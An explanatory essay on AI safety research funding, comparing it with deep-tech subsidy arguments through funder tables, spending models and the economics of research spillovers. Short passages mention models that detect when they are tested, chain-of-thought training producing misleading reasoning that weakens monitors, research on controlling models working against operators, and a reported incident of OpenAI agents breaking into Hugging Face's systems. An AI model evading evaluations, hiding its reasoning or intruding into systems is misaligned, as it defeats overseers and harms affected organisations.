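# Does the deep-tech market-failure argument explain why AI safety research is underfunded?

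## What are deep tech and AI safety research, and how is each paid for?

Deep tech ventures are built on new science or engineering and need long development before they can sell anything. One example is a company trying to build a fusion power plant. Governments give such ventures grants and buy shares in them, and they usually justify the spending as a cure for market failure. A market failure occurs when private incentives lead to too much or too little of something, judged by its value to society. The claim is that deep tech gets too little investment because private investors avoid projects that cost a lot, may well fail and earn nothing for years.

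AI safety research aims to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI systems. Many of the people who do or fund it think it is underfunded. Like deep tech, it is technical, uncertain and often far from any product, but the two fields differ in who does the work, who wants the results and where the money comes from. The similarities alone are therefore not enough to show that the argument for deep-tech subsidies also applies to AI safety research. If it does apply, governments could use their experience of running deep-tech programmes.

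### Deep tech

Swati Chaturvedi, who founded a platform for investing in science-based start-ups, coined the term "deep tech" in 2015, according to *What is "Deep Tech" and what are Deep Tech Ventures?*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) note by Basilio Ruiz de Apodaca, Murray and Frolund. HTGF's *Global Deep Tech Report 2026*, written jointly by academics and venture investors, compares six definitions and finds that they share a core of frontier science or engineering, intellectual property that is hard to imitate, and roughly 7 to 15 years of research and development before anything goes on sale.

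Basilio Ruiz de Apodaca and colleagues prefer to define deep tech by what makes its projects hard to fund. A list of sectors would go out of date as those sectors matured. They name two barriers, information asymmetry and capital intensity. Scientists know more about whether an idea will work than an investor can find out, and testing it takes a great deal of money. Both barriers stem from uncertainty about whether the technology works, how regulators will treat it, whether anyone will buy it, and whether it can be manufactured reliably. However, the same note cites McKinsey data in which deep-tech start-ups did not necessarily need more capital than other successful tech start-ups that were trying to scale, which weakens the case for the capital barrier.

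Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which left MIT in 2018, is a very clear example of deep tech. It wants to sell electricity from fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026), a post on the company's own blog, traces its path to a 2016 experiment in which MIT physicists set a record with a tokamak, a type of fusion machine. By August 2026 the company had raised $4 billion, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026), and it plans to deliver its first power to the grid in the early 2030s. If it keeps to that schedule, it will sell its first electricity at least a dozen years after its founding. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that the chief executive described the demonstration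 machine that month as "about 80% complete". Experts still disagree about when fusion will be commercial.

Another example is Boston Metal, which has a process for making steel with electricity instead of coal (Nedayvoda, Delavelle and colleagues, *Financing Deep Tech*, 2021). Steel already has a market, but the new process may not be able to make enough of it at a price buyers will accept, and finding out means building plants.

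Both companies want a product to sell. Basilio Ruiz de Apodaca and colleagues write that deep-tech ventures' "end goal is not to produce abstract knowledge". AI companies are deep tech too, and HTGF counts 3,900 "Novel AI" start-ups, more than in any other segment, with average funding of $44 million each. So a good deal of AI safety research happens inside deep-tech companies, which is one reason it is hard to compare AI safety research with deep tech.

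### Five kinds of safety research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, limits AI safety research to technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which excludes policy research. The contributors came from AI developers, government safety institutes, universities and civil society, which are roughly the groups that do the research. Researchers divide the field in many ways, but five kinds of work cover most of it.

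Training methods aim to make a model behave as its makers intend. The standard one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they rated well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several more, such as adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model with prompts designed to make it misbehave and then train it to resist them. AI developers do most of this work and use the results in the products they sell. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates the staff at more than 500 full-time equivalents, funded by most of the industry. That number is best treated as a guess, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and a commenter found invented titles in another part of the list.

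Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a model produce which behaviour. They have to because a language model is an enormous set of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody wrote down what the numbers mean. Both AI developers and university groups do this research. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists the potential users of this work as red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), operators watching a model in use, and human overseers who need to know when a model is deceiving them. Much of this use is still only hoped for, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that interpretability methods were neither common nor known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model.

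Evaluations test what a model does or could do, without explaining how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, uses this distinction to separate evaluations from interpretability. An evaluation might measure how much a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers evaluate their own models, and academics, independent testers and state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run evaluations. The people deciding whether to release a model use the results. Many large developers have published frameworks under which a bad enough result triggers extra safeguards or stops the release, and Casper and Mindermann note that these decisions can concern systems that cost billions of dollars. Evaluations have a growing weakness because some models can now detect when they are being tested.

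Monitoring starts once people are using the model. The company that runs it can screen inputs, filter outputs, track the model's internal computations, or look for signs of a harmful plan in its chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering). The company can then block the answer, log the incident or shut the system down. Developers build many of these tools and specialist firms sell others. The company running the model uses them, and it would take the blame if something went wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe the tools as widely used and often effective, but weaker against an attacker who sets out to beat them. If developers train a model to produce a harmless-looking chain of thought, it can also learn to write misleading reasoning, which makes monitoring that reasoning much less useful.

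Theory is research on AI systems in general, including ones nobody has built. Some theorists study corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Others try to prove that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. Academics, small nonprofits and independent researchers do most of this work, and its first readers are other researchers. If a theorem turned out to matter for real systems, every developer could use it without permission. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which sorts safety papers by topic, counts 32 on the formal theory of corrigibility and 74 on decision theory, against 203 on the science of evaluations. Paper counts are a poor guide to research on training methods, however, because companies do not have to publish what they do to their own models.

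### Grants, equity and venture funds

A grant pays for a piece of work, and the recipient does not have to pay it back. The funder may get a report or a published paper, but no share of any profit. An equity investment buys part of a company. The company owes no interest and has no repayment date, and the investor gets the money back only if the company pays out profits or somebody later buys the stake.

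A venture fund is a pool of money for buying equity in young companies. OECD's *Start-up driven innovation and growth* divides this funding into stages, from seed money for a first concept to growth money for firms close to an "exit". The fund gets paid at the exit, when a bigger firm buys the company or the company lists on a stock exchange. Most companies never reach an exit, so the few that do have to make up for the rest. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and aims to return $300 million, three times its backers' money, after ten years. Seven companies fail and two return just what went in. The tenth then has to bring in $280 million, and if the fund owns a fifth of it, the whole company must sell for $1.4 billion. Before investing in any company, a fund manager therefore wants to believe it could sell for that much.

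Investors can wait a long time for an exit. *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) reported the first stock market listing of a fusion company in July 2026. By then, the industry had raised $14.2 billion since 2021 for a technology still unproven at commercial scale.

Deep-tech companies usually raise grants first and equity later. According to Nedayvoda and colleagues, university and government programmes pay while the technology is still in the laboratory, and many venture funds wait to invest until a company has its first contract. Some governments provide both grants and equity. The European Innovation Council, the European Union's main deep-tech funder, has €1.4 billion for 2026, according to the European Commission's *New €1.4 Billion Boost for Europe’s Deep-Tech Scale-Ups* (2025). Smaller companies can apply to it for grants of up to €2.5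 million and equity of up to €30 million, as The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* reported. The equity is called public venture capital: the state either invests as a shareholder or puts money into a fund. Private investors often take part, and *Understanding Government Venture Capital*, an OECD working paper, describes them managing the state's fund or investing alongside it.

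Safety research has different sources of funding. AI developers pay for most training and monitoring work out of their own budgets, which come from customers and shareholders. Equity therefore funds some safety research, but the investors are buying a stake in something else. Philanthropic foundations give grants to nonprofits and academics. One of them, Coefficient Giving, funded the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. Governments run safety institutes and make some research grants, and venture funds have backed start-ups that sell testing or monitoring.

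### Public goods, externalities and spillovers

Arguments about who should pay for research often rely on the economic concept of a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others (non-rival) and which people cannot easily be kept from using (non-excludable). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts goods by these two properties. Ocean fish are a common good because they are open to everyone, but each catch leaves fewer. A satellite network is a club good because it can add a subscriber without reducing service for the rest, but its operator can refuse people who don't pay. A stable climate is a public good because everyone benefits from it without using it up.

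People can free-ride on a public good because they benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety may have this problem, since a company pays for its safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefit. A low risk of catastrophe is a public good, but a safety technique that one laboratory keeps secret is not, because the laboratory can stop others from using it.

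An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the deal that caused it. If a company sells access to a model and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the harm to the hospital is a negative externality. If research prevents the break-in, the benefit to the hospital is a positive externality, though the hospital will probably never know about it.

A knowledge spillover is the value of a research result that goes to people who did not pay for it. If one AI developer publishes a better monitor, its rivals can soon use it too. The world benefits, but the developer has less commercial reason to fund the work. Spillovers also occur outside safety research, as when a published fusion result helps rival fusion companies. Companies don't always object to sharing what they learn. Casper and Mindermann give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete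 for customers but collaborate on aviation safety information.

### Three tests

Suppose somebody claims that safety research is short of money for the same reasons as fusion. How would one check?

Deep-tech projects are hard to fund because they need large sums up front, outside investors cannot judge their returns, and revenue takes a long time to arrive. Whether safety research faces the same barriers has to be checked separately for training methods, interpretability, evaluations, monitoring and theory, because a project to produce a proof has little in common with one to build a working monitor.

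A barrier can be real without being the reason investors stay away. Building a restaurant in an empty desert is expensive, but lower building costs would not attract investors, because there would still be no customers. We can test whether those barriers explain the lack of private funding by asking whether a private investor would pay for a piece of safety research if it were cheap, quick and easy for an outsider to judge. If not, something else is keeping investors away.

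The deep-tech remedies, grants and public venture capital, have to be assessed separately for safety research. A grant requires only that somebody do the work, while equity requires a company that somebody will eventually want to own. Even if a remedy worked, that would not prove that the deep-tech market-failure argument explains the underfunding, because a grant covers a researcher's salary whatever the reason nobody else would.

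## Is AI safety research underfunded?

Funders expect to give AI safety about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so complaints about underfunding from even two years ago are out of date. The new total is still tiny compared with what technology companies spend on AI. It is also far below what some economists think society should pay to avoid a catastrophe, although their estimates depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Yet some projects now struggle to find people rather than money. Whether the field is underfunded therefore depends on which of these comparisons is used.

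### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

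A few very large grants explain part of the jump. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The money is for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that may be working against their operators, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Because some grants cover several years, the amount committed in a year is not the same as the amount spent that year. Epoch's work may be useful to safety researchers, but it isn't really safety research.

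Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is a platform where people post projects and donors choose which to fund.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | What to know about the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The 2025 figure adds up two whole funds, one of them for catastrophic risks in general |
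| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate, which includes defence against biological and cyber attacks |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit, which also covers other causes such as animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | A plan, which includes work on governance |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Includes efforts to restrict AI |
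| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | The expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Mostly estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Mainly academic research |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Some of this money comes from funders higher up |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 | Counts some money twice |

Some money is counted twice, but not much. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, for example, which makes grants of its own, but the four smaller funders together account for only $33 million. A bigger problem is that the total mixes technical research with other causes. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the grants behind its $250 million, and its programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. Even if half of the total goes to something other than technical research, more than $900 million would remain, which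 is more than the entire sum for 2025.

The table leaves out government programmes and, more importantly, whatever AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which they don't publish. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that the people whose job is to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Arb Research's rough count is higher, at more than 500 people for training methods alone. If each of them cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, an invented but reasonable figure, companies would be spending at least another half a billion dollars. A company would have trouble working out even its own safety spending, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests also improves the product.

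### Next to spending on AI

People who think safety research is underfunded often point out that far more money goes into making AI powerful. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own forecasts and gets $720 billion to $740 billion, with more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Over the year, the four companies are expected to spend about $390 for every $1 that all 13 funders expect to give.

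The comparison isn't quite fair, because data centres run email and online shops as well as AI, and most of their AI computing serves customers.

A narrower comparison is with the costs of a single AI company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026. That is almost five times what the 13 funders expect to give in the full year. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing in the years ahead. Press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, which is 60 times what the funders gave that year. These are costs of all kinds, and some of the money presumably pays for safety work.

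The gap has been narrowing in relative terms. Between 2024 and 2026, the four big companies' capital spending almost tripled, while Coefficient's commitments rose about sixfold, from roughly 0.07% of that spending to 0.14%.

Nobody knows what percentage of AI spending should go to safety, and there may be no right answer. A city bases its fire brigade's budget on how many fires there are and how much damage another fire engine would prevent, not on a fixed share of what builders spend on houses. If chips became half as expensive, the percentage would look much better without any additional safety researchers. More powerful models probably do need more testing, so safety budgets should grow along with AI in some way, but we can't tell from that whether $1.9 billion is enough.

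### What the risk would justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much people should pay to reduce this risk if everyone contributes and each person cares only about their own life.

Imagine a population of identical people. Each has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on lowering the risk that AI kills everyone, and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The catastrophe happens at the end of a period of about ten years or not at all. Its probability is δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. Each person wants to make this sum as large as possible:

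*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u* is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the benefit of all the years after the danger has passed, and β makes those later years count for slightly less. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it brings in safety:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

The left side is the benefit of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(*x*) is how much the risk falls when people spend one more dollar on safety. It is easier to think about this in percentages, so let η be the elasticity of risk to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In symbols η = −δ′(*x*) × *x* / δ(*x*), which means that −δ′(*x*) equals η × δ(*x*) / *x*. Putting this into the equation, multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing both by *u*′(*c*) × *c* gives:

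*x* / *c* = η × δ(*x*) × β*V* / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, then *x* / *c* is the same as *s* / (1 − *s*). The last term on the right is the value of the rest of a person's life, counted in years of present consumption. So:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = elasticity of risk to spending × risk × value of life

Jones uses low numbers to get a cautious answer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when writing safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Jones assumes a risk of 1% over the next two decades and an elasticity of 0.01, which means that raising spending by 1% would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and *s* itself is also about 1.8% of income.

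That comes to roughly $1,500 per American per year. If Americans alone had paid for everything in the funders' table, it would have cost them about $5 each. Paying $1,500 is a good deal only if everyone does it, because one person paying alone would hardly change the risk.

The elasticity is the weak point because it depends on how much people already spend, so Jones also builds a fuller model with a curve for how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody does anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This is far more than 1.8% because the elasticity in the fuller model is 0.275, about 27 times the cautious figure.

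Changing one assumption at a time changes optimal spending a lot. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population.

The optimal spending is sometimes zero, because the first dollar can buy less than a dollar of safety. Jones approximates what it buys by multiplying two numbers. The first is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk. In the baseline the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, so they would pay 0.5% of the value of the rest of a life. By the end of the decade that value is about 120 years of consumption, which makes the payment 0.6 of a year's income. The second number measures how well the spending works. A year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and multiplying that half by the ten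 years available gives 5. The product of 0.6 and 5 is 3, so the first dollar buys about $3 of safety. People should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, because the first dollar would then buy only 30 cents of safety, or if the spending works only a fifth as well, because it would then buy 60 cents.

This makes the 15.8% look much less reliable. An error of a factor of five in one input can reduce the optimum to zero, and it's unlikely that anyone knows how well safety spending works that precisely. Jones accounts for the uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The average optimum is 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in 65.1%. Actual spending is less than 0.01% of American GDP, so in nearly all the runs society should be spending either vastly more than it does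 or nothing. The percentages of runs depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the probabilities that each answer is right.

*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* adds people's concern for strangers to the calculation, estimating it from existing foreign aid budgets. ("EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Including that concern more than doubles the 1.8%.

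Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get even larger numbers with a different method. They estimate what share of consumption people would give up, every year and forever, to guarantee a future in which AI is safe and makes everyone rich, instead of facing one in which it might kill everyone. Even when the risk is about 1%, which they place at the very bottom of the range among AI experts, they find that people would give up at least 10%. They call the present underinvestment "colossal".

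That conclusion seems too quick, because what people would pay for complete safety is not what they should spend on research that may not deliver it. A dying patient might give everything for a cure, but that's no reason to spend everything on a drug that probably won't work. Growiec and Prettner have no term for how well safety research works, which in Jones's model helps determine whether to spend a huge amount or nothing. Their figures for actual spending are also old. They cite $50 million for 2020, and the 2026 total is about 37 times that.

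Some people reject the premise that the risk is large. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, mentions critics in the AI industry who think safety fears are overstated, and Growiec and Prettner describe a view, common among economists, that fears of extinction and hopes of explosive growth are both exaggerated. But Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These are opinions, and the researchers could all be wrong in the same direction. Still, to justify spending nothing because the risk is low, someone would have to be confident that it is well below 1%, and it's hard to see what would support that confidence. Jones's model also counts only extinction, and someone who thinks extinction is absurd may still want research that stops a model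 from helping somebody break into a hospital's computers.

The other objection is that the research doesn't work, which even people who are very worried about AI can believe. Growiec and Prettner write that training on human ratings, today's standard method, will not work for AI that outperforms people at everything. If they are right, spending more to refine that method would do little to reduce the danger. Someone who expected all the other methods to fail too would want AI companies to stop rather than researchers to get bigger grants. This objection is harder to answer than doubts about the risk, because we have no survey or accident record from which to estimate how much danger a million dollars of safety research removes. It is a better argument against spending 15.8% of GDP than against spending a few billion dollars, because finding out which methods work might take a few billion.

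### Do good projects go without money?

One way to look for a shortage without estimating the risk is to check whether funders turn away capable people with good plans for lack of money.

In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme under Manifund, gave away $1 million. It received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000, according to Manifund. Reviewers had endorsed 91. Another 58 grants of average size would have cost less than $1.8 million, about a thousandth of the almost $2 billion that all the funders expected to give that year. Some of those projects may have found money elsewhere, because another funder, Lightcone Commons, imports grantmaking.ai's applications. Still, it's strange for a field with that much money to leave projects of this size waiting.

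Low acceptance rates alone are much weaker evidence of underfunding. The Corrigibility Research Fund funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, but that doesn't show how many of the rest were good.

Bigger funders have tended to find more money when they liked the proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, after planning for $14 million to $28 million. Lightcone Commons went from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million. If the field had run out of good projects, these funders would more likely have come in under budget. But they did find the extra money, so it wasn't really scarce for projects of this kind.

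Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. Other funders also have few staff for the money they handle. According to Manifund's bulletin, the 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 people working full time on AI safety, including operations and communications staff, which works out to about $13 million a year per person. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people for its entire programme on AI risks.

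Because funders have few people to read proposals, they offer few ways to submit one. None of the five largest funders has a general application open to any safety researcher, although Coefficient has open calls for training programmes and for people who want to start organisations. Macroscopic doesn't reply to most of the proposals it gets. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on two of its calls by the summer of 2026 but had announced none by November. Researchers whose proposals go unread don't get funded, but more money would not help them unless the funders also hired people to read proposals.

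Coefficient Giving also thinks that promising projects outnumber the people who could work on them. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find founders, especially people who now work at leading AI companies, and it offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It would have little need to advertise if it were already turning away many good founders. When Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, wanted to set up an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety, Coefficient approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

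Coefficient is recruiting, and a rich funder will notice a shortage of people before a shortage of money. The applicants whom grantmaking.ai turned down would disagree. Both can be right, because they are talking about different projects. A famous mathematician can get $10 million in under two weeks, while an unknown researcher with a good idea may struggle to get $30,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, made 100 to 200 of them a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. BlueDot has filled some of the gap with more than 1,200 small grants totalling $9 million.

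Money also affects the shortage of people, because higher pay attracts them. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to raise salaries to compete for staff, and BlueDot pays up to $200,000 to people who switch careers into AI safety or biosecurity. Training and hiring take time, however, so the shortage of researchers in 2026 is probably partly due to low funding in 2023 and 2024. But higher pay doesn't add researchers to the field when it only moves them from an AI company's safety team to a nonprofit.

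### Where the money comes from

Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. According to Smith, most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes since it began came from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn put in the other $34 million. Both men have also given to Lightcone Commons, so someone who applies to all three funders may be asking the same two donors for money.

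AI safety has so few donors that it can lose a lot of funding when one of them changes its plans. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that the money doesn't seem to have arrived, and the plan is no longer on the foundation's website. That $20 million would have been more than a tenth of what Coefficient committed in 2024.

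The next donors will have made their money from AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and many of Anthropic's founders and employees plan to give away part of their shares. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate that these three groups will have about $370 billion for philanthropy, or roughly $37 billion a year if they give away a tenth of it annually. That money is for all causes, but if 5% of the annual amount went to AI safety, the field's funding would about double. The estimate assumes that both companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed to do so on 26 October 2026, but its *Form S-1* (2026) did not yet give a share price.

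People who got rich from AI companies have already paid for something close to independent checks on those companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, was one of two outside groups that investigated. Coefficient has also invested in some AI safety companies, and by default it gives those shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the AI policies it supports. Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. If the new wealth arrives, a funder with a rule like that will have to turn down a lot of money.

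TNW argues that funding for scrutiny of AI now depends on AI share prices, so a crash would shrink the budget just when scrutiny mattered most. How much scrutiny would matter then depends on what caused the crash. If investors lost interest because AI had stopped improving, the world would also need less safety research. A crash after a serious accident would be worse, because donors would have lost much of their money when demand for the research suddenly rose.

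## Why would private investors underfund deep tech?

Deep-tech projects are expensive, risky and slow, but these traits are not market failures in themselves. Investors are right to turn down a project that will probably cost more than it is worth to society. Subsidies make sense when investors turn down projects that would leave society better off. This can happen because other people get much of the benefit of research without paying for it, or because of flaws in how investors supply money.

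### A $100 million project

A hypothetical project costs $100 million now and has a 20% chance of creating $2 billion of value for society in ten years. The firm funding it can turn half of that value into income (its captured share), and the rest goes to customers and competitors. The firm's expected payoff is 20% of $1 billion, or $200 million.

That money is ten years away, so it is worth less than $200 million today. If the firm could earn 5% a year by putting its money somewhere else, the payoff is worth:

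$200 million / 1.05¹⁰ = $123 million

This is more than the project costs, so a firm with $100 million in the bank should go ahead. Most start-ups have to ask investors for it. Suppose the investors are wary of research they can't judge and demand 15% a year. To them the same payoff is worth:

$200 million / 1.15¹⁰ = $49 million

Nobody invests unless a government gives the firm a grant of about $51 million, leaving investors to pay the other $49 million. The grant looks like a good deal for the public because society's expected benefit, 20% of $2 billion, is worth $246 million today at a 5% discount rate, while the total cost is $100 million.

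The size of the project doesn't matter here, because the firm and the investors would make the same decisions if every sum were ten times as large. According to *The Challenges of 'Tough Tech'*, the large sums that companies need during development are a major obstacle to investing in "tough tech", another name for deep tech. A single fund may be unable to pay $1 billion, but several funds can share the cost, as they have for fusion.

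Risk alone isn't a good reason to refuse either. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, points out that a project is worth doing if its expected return beats the market's, however widely the possible results vary. An investor who puts everything into one project with a 20% chance of success has an 80% chance of losing it all, but spreading the money over 20 such independent projects cuts that chance to about 1%. Spreading helps less if the projects tend to fail together, for example because they all depend on the same regulator.

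If we keep everything else in the example the same and change only the chance of success, we can see when the market goes wrong:

| Chance of success | Would a firm with its own money go ahead? | Would investors who demand 15% pay? | Is it worth the cost to society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | No | No | No |
| 8% to 16% | No | No | Yes |
| 16% to 40% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Above 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

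If the project's chance of success is below 8%, it is too risky to be worth funding, and nobody will fund it. Between 8% and 16%, even a rich firm would refuse, because it would pay the whole cost and get only half the benefit. From 16% to 40%, the firm would go ahead if it had the money, and the only obstacle is the return investors demand.

### Who benefits from research

Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, set out the older of the two arguments, about knowledge spillovers, in a 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. Scientists doing basic research often can't predict what it will lead to. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera and later reused them in another experiment. A fresh culture that should have killed them had no effect, and Pasteur set out to learn why. A company with one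 product will probably have no use for a surprise like that, even if it is worth a great deal to others. Nelson therefore expected companies to do much basic research only if they sold many different things.

Arrow treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Patents help only partly, because no patent office could keep track of everyone who benefits from a discovery. If a firm's tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, everyone who uses the metal for that reason ought to pay the firm, and so should anyone who gets the idea of testing similar metals and anyone who benefits from what those tests find. Arrow concludes that firms will underinvest in research, especially basic research, because the results of basic research are used mainly in other research.

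A firm that charges for its knowledge will recover more of its costs, but fewer people will use what it found. Telling one more manufacturer about the metal costs almost nothing, so ideally every manufacturer would know about it.

Private investors may underfund major inventions more than minor ones. Suppose a part costs $10 to make in a competitive industry, and a new process cuts the cost to $9. The inventor can charge manufacturers $1 a part. The price stays at $10, and the inventor gets the entire benefit. Now suppose the process cuts the cost to $2 instead. The inventor might earn the most by letting the price fall to $7, because many more people would buy the part. The inventor then gets $5 a part, but not the $3 that buyers save. Arrow tentatively suggests that this creates a bias against radical inventions, which are what deep-tech companies are trying to make.

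However, companies do keep some of the value of what they discover. Hall and Lerner (2009), in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, cite surveys in which copying a manufacturing invention could cost 50% to 75% as much as inventing it. Companies also need their own researchers to understand what rivals have found, which gives them a reason to do research even when much of it leaks out. These points suggest a smaller shortfall, but they don't rule one out, and many of the studies Hall and Lerner review find that research earns more for society than for the firm that paid for it. The return may even rise as knowledge accumulates, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), because people invent things by combining ideas, and doubling the number of ideas from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from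 45 to 190. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) considers several theoretical objections to public support but still favors it.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agrees with most of the 1959 paper but now thinks "market failure" poorly explains why universities and public laboratories do research. They have their own customs and strengths, which we can't understand just by listing what companies do badly. Nelson also came to think that economists, Nelson and Arrow included, had treated uncertainty too neatly. In many cases nobody imagined how a technology would turn out, so nobody could have put a probability on it. This criticism fairly applies to the 20% in the example above, because a government calculating the right grant for a real project would have to make up a similar number.

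Spillovers are a stronger reason to fund laboratory science publicly than to subsidise the deep-tech companies that build on it. A company that has built a working fusion plant can sell the electricity and patent parts of the machine. Its rivals will learn something from the first plant, including that one can be built, but the company is much better placed to earn money from its work than Pasteur was. The case for subsidising the later stages therefore depends more on problems in the supply of capital.

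### Why outsiders want a higher return

Hall and Lerner describe a financing gap that can remain even after patents or subsidies have dealt with spillovers. Because outside money costs more than a firm's own, a project may be worth doing for a firm that can fund it itself but still fail to attract outside investors.

Private investors underfund deep tech mainly because inventors know more about their projects than investors do. Suppose that half of the start-ups looking for $100 million have a 20% chance of success, like the one in the example, and the other half have a 5% chance. All of them claim a 20% chance. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a good project is worth $123 million to its investors and a bad one $31 million. An investor who can't tell them apart pays $100 million for something worth $77 million on average, so it is sensible to refuse everyone, and the good projects go unfunded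 too. Economists call this a "lemons" problem, after the American word for a bad used car.

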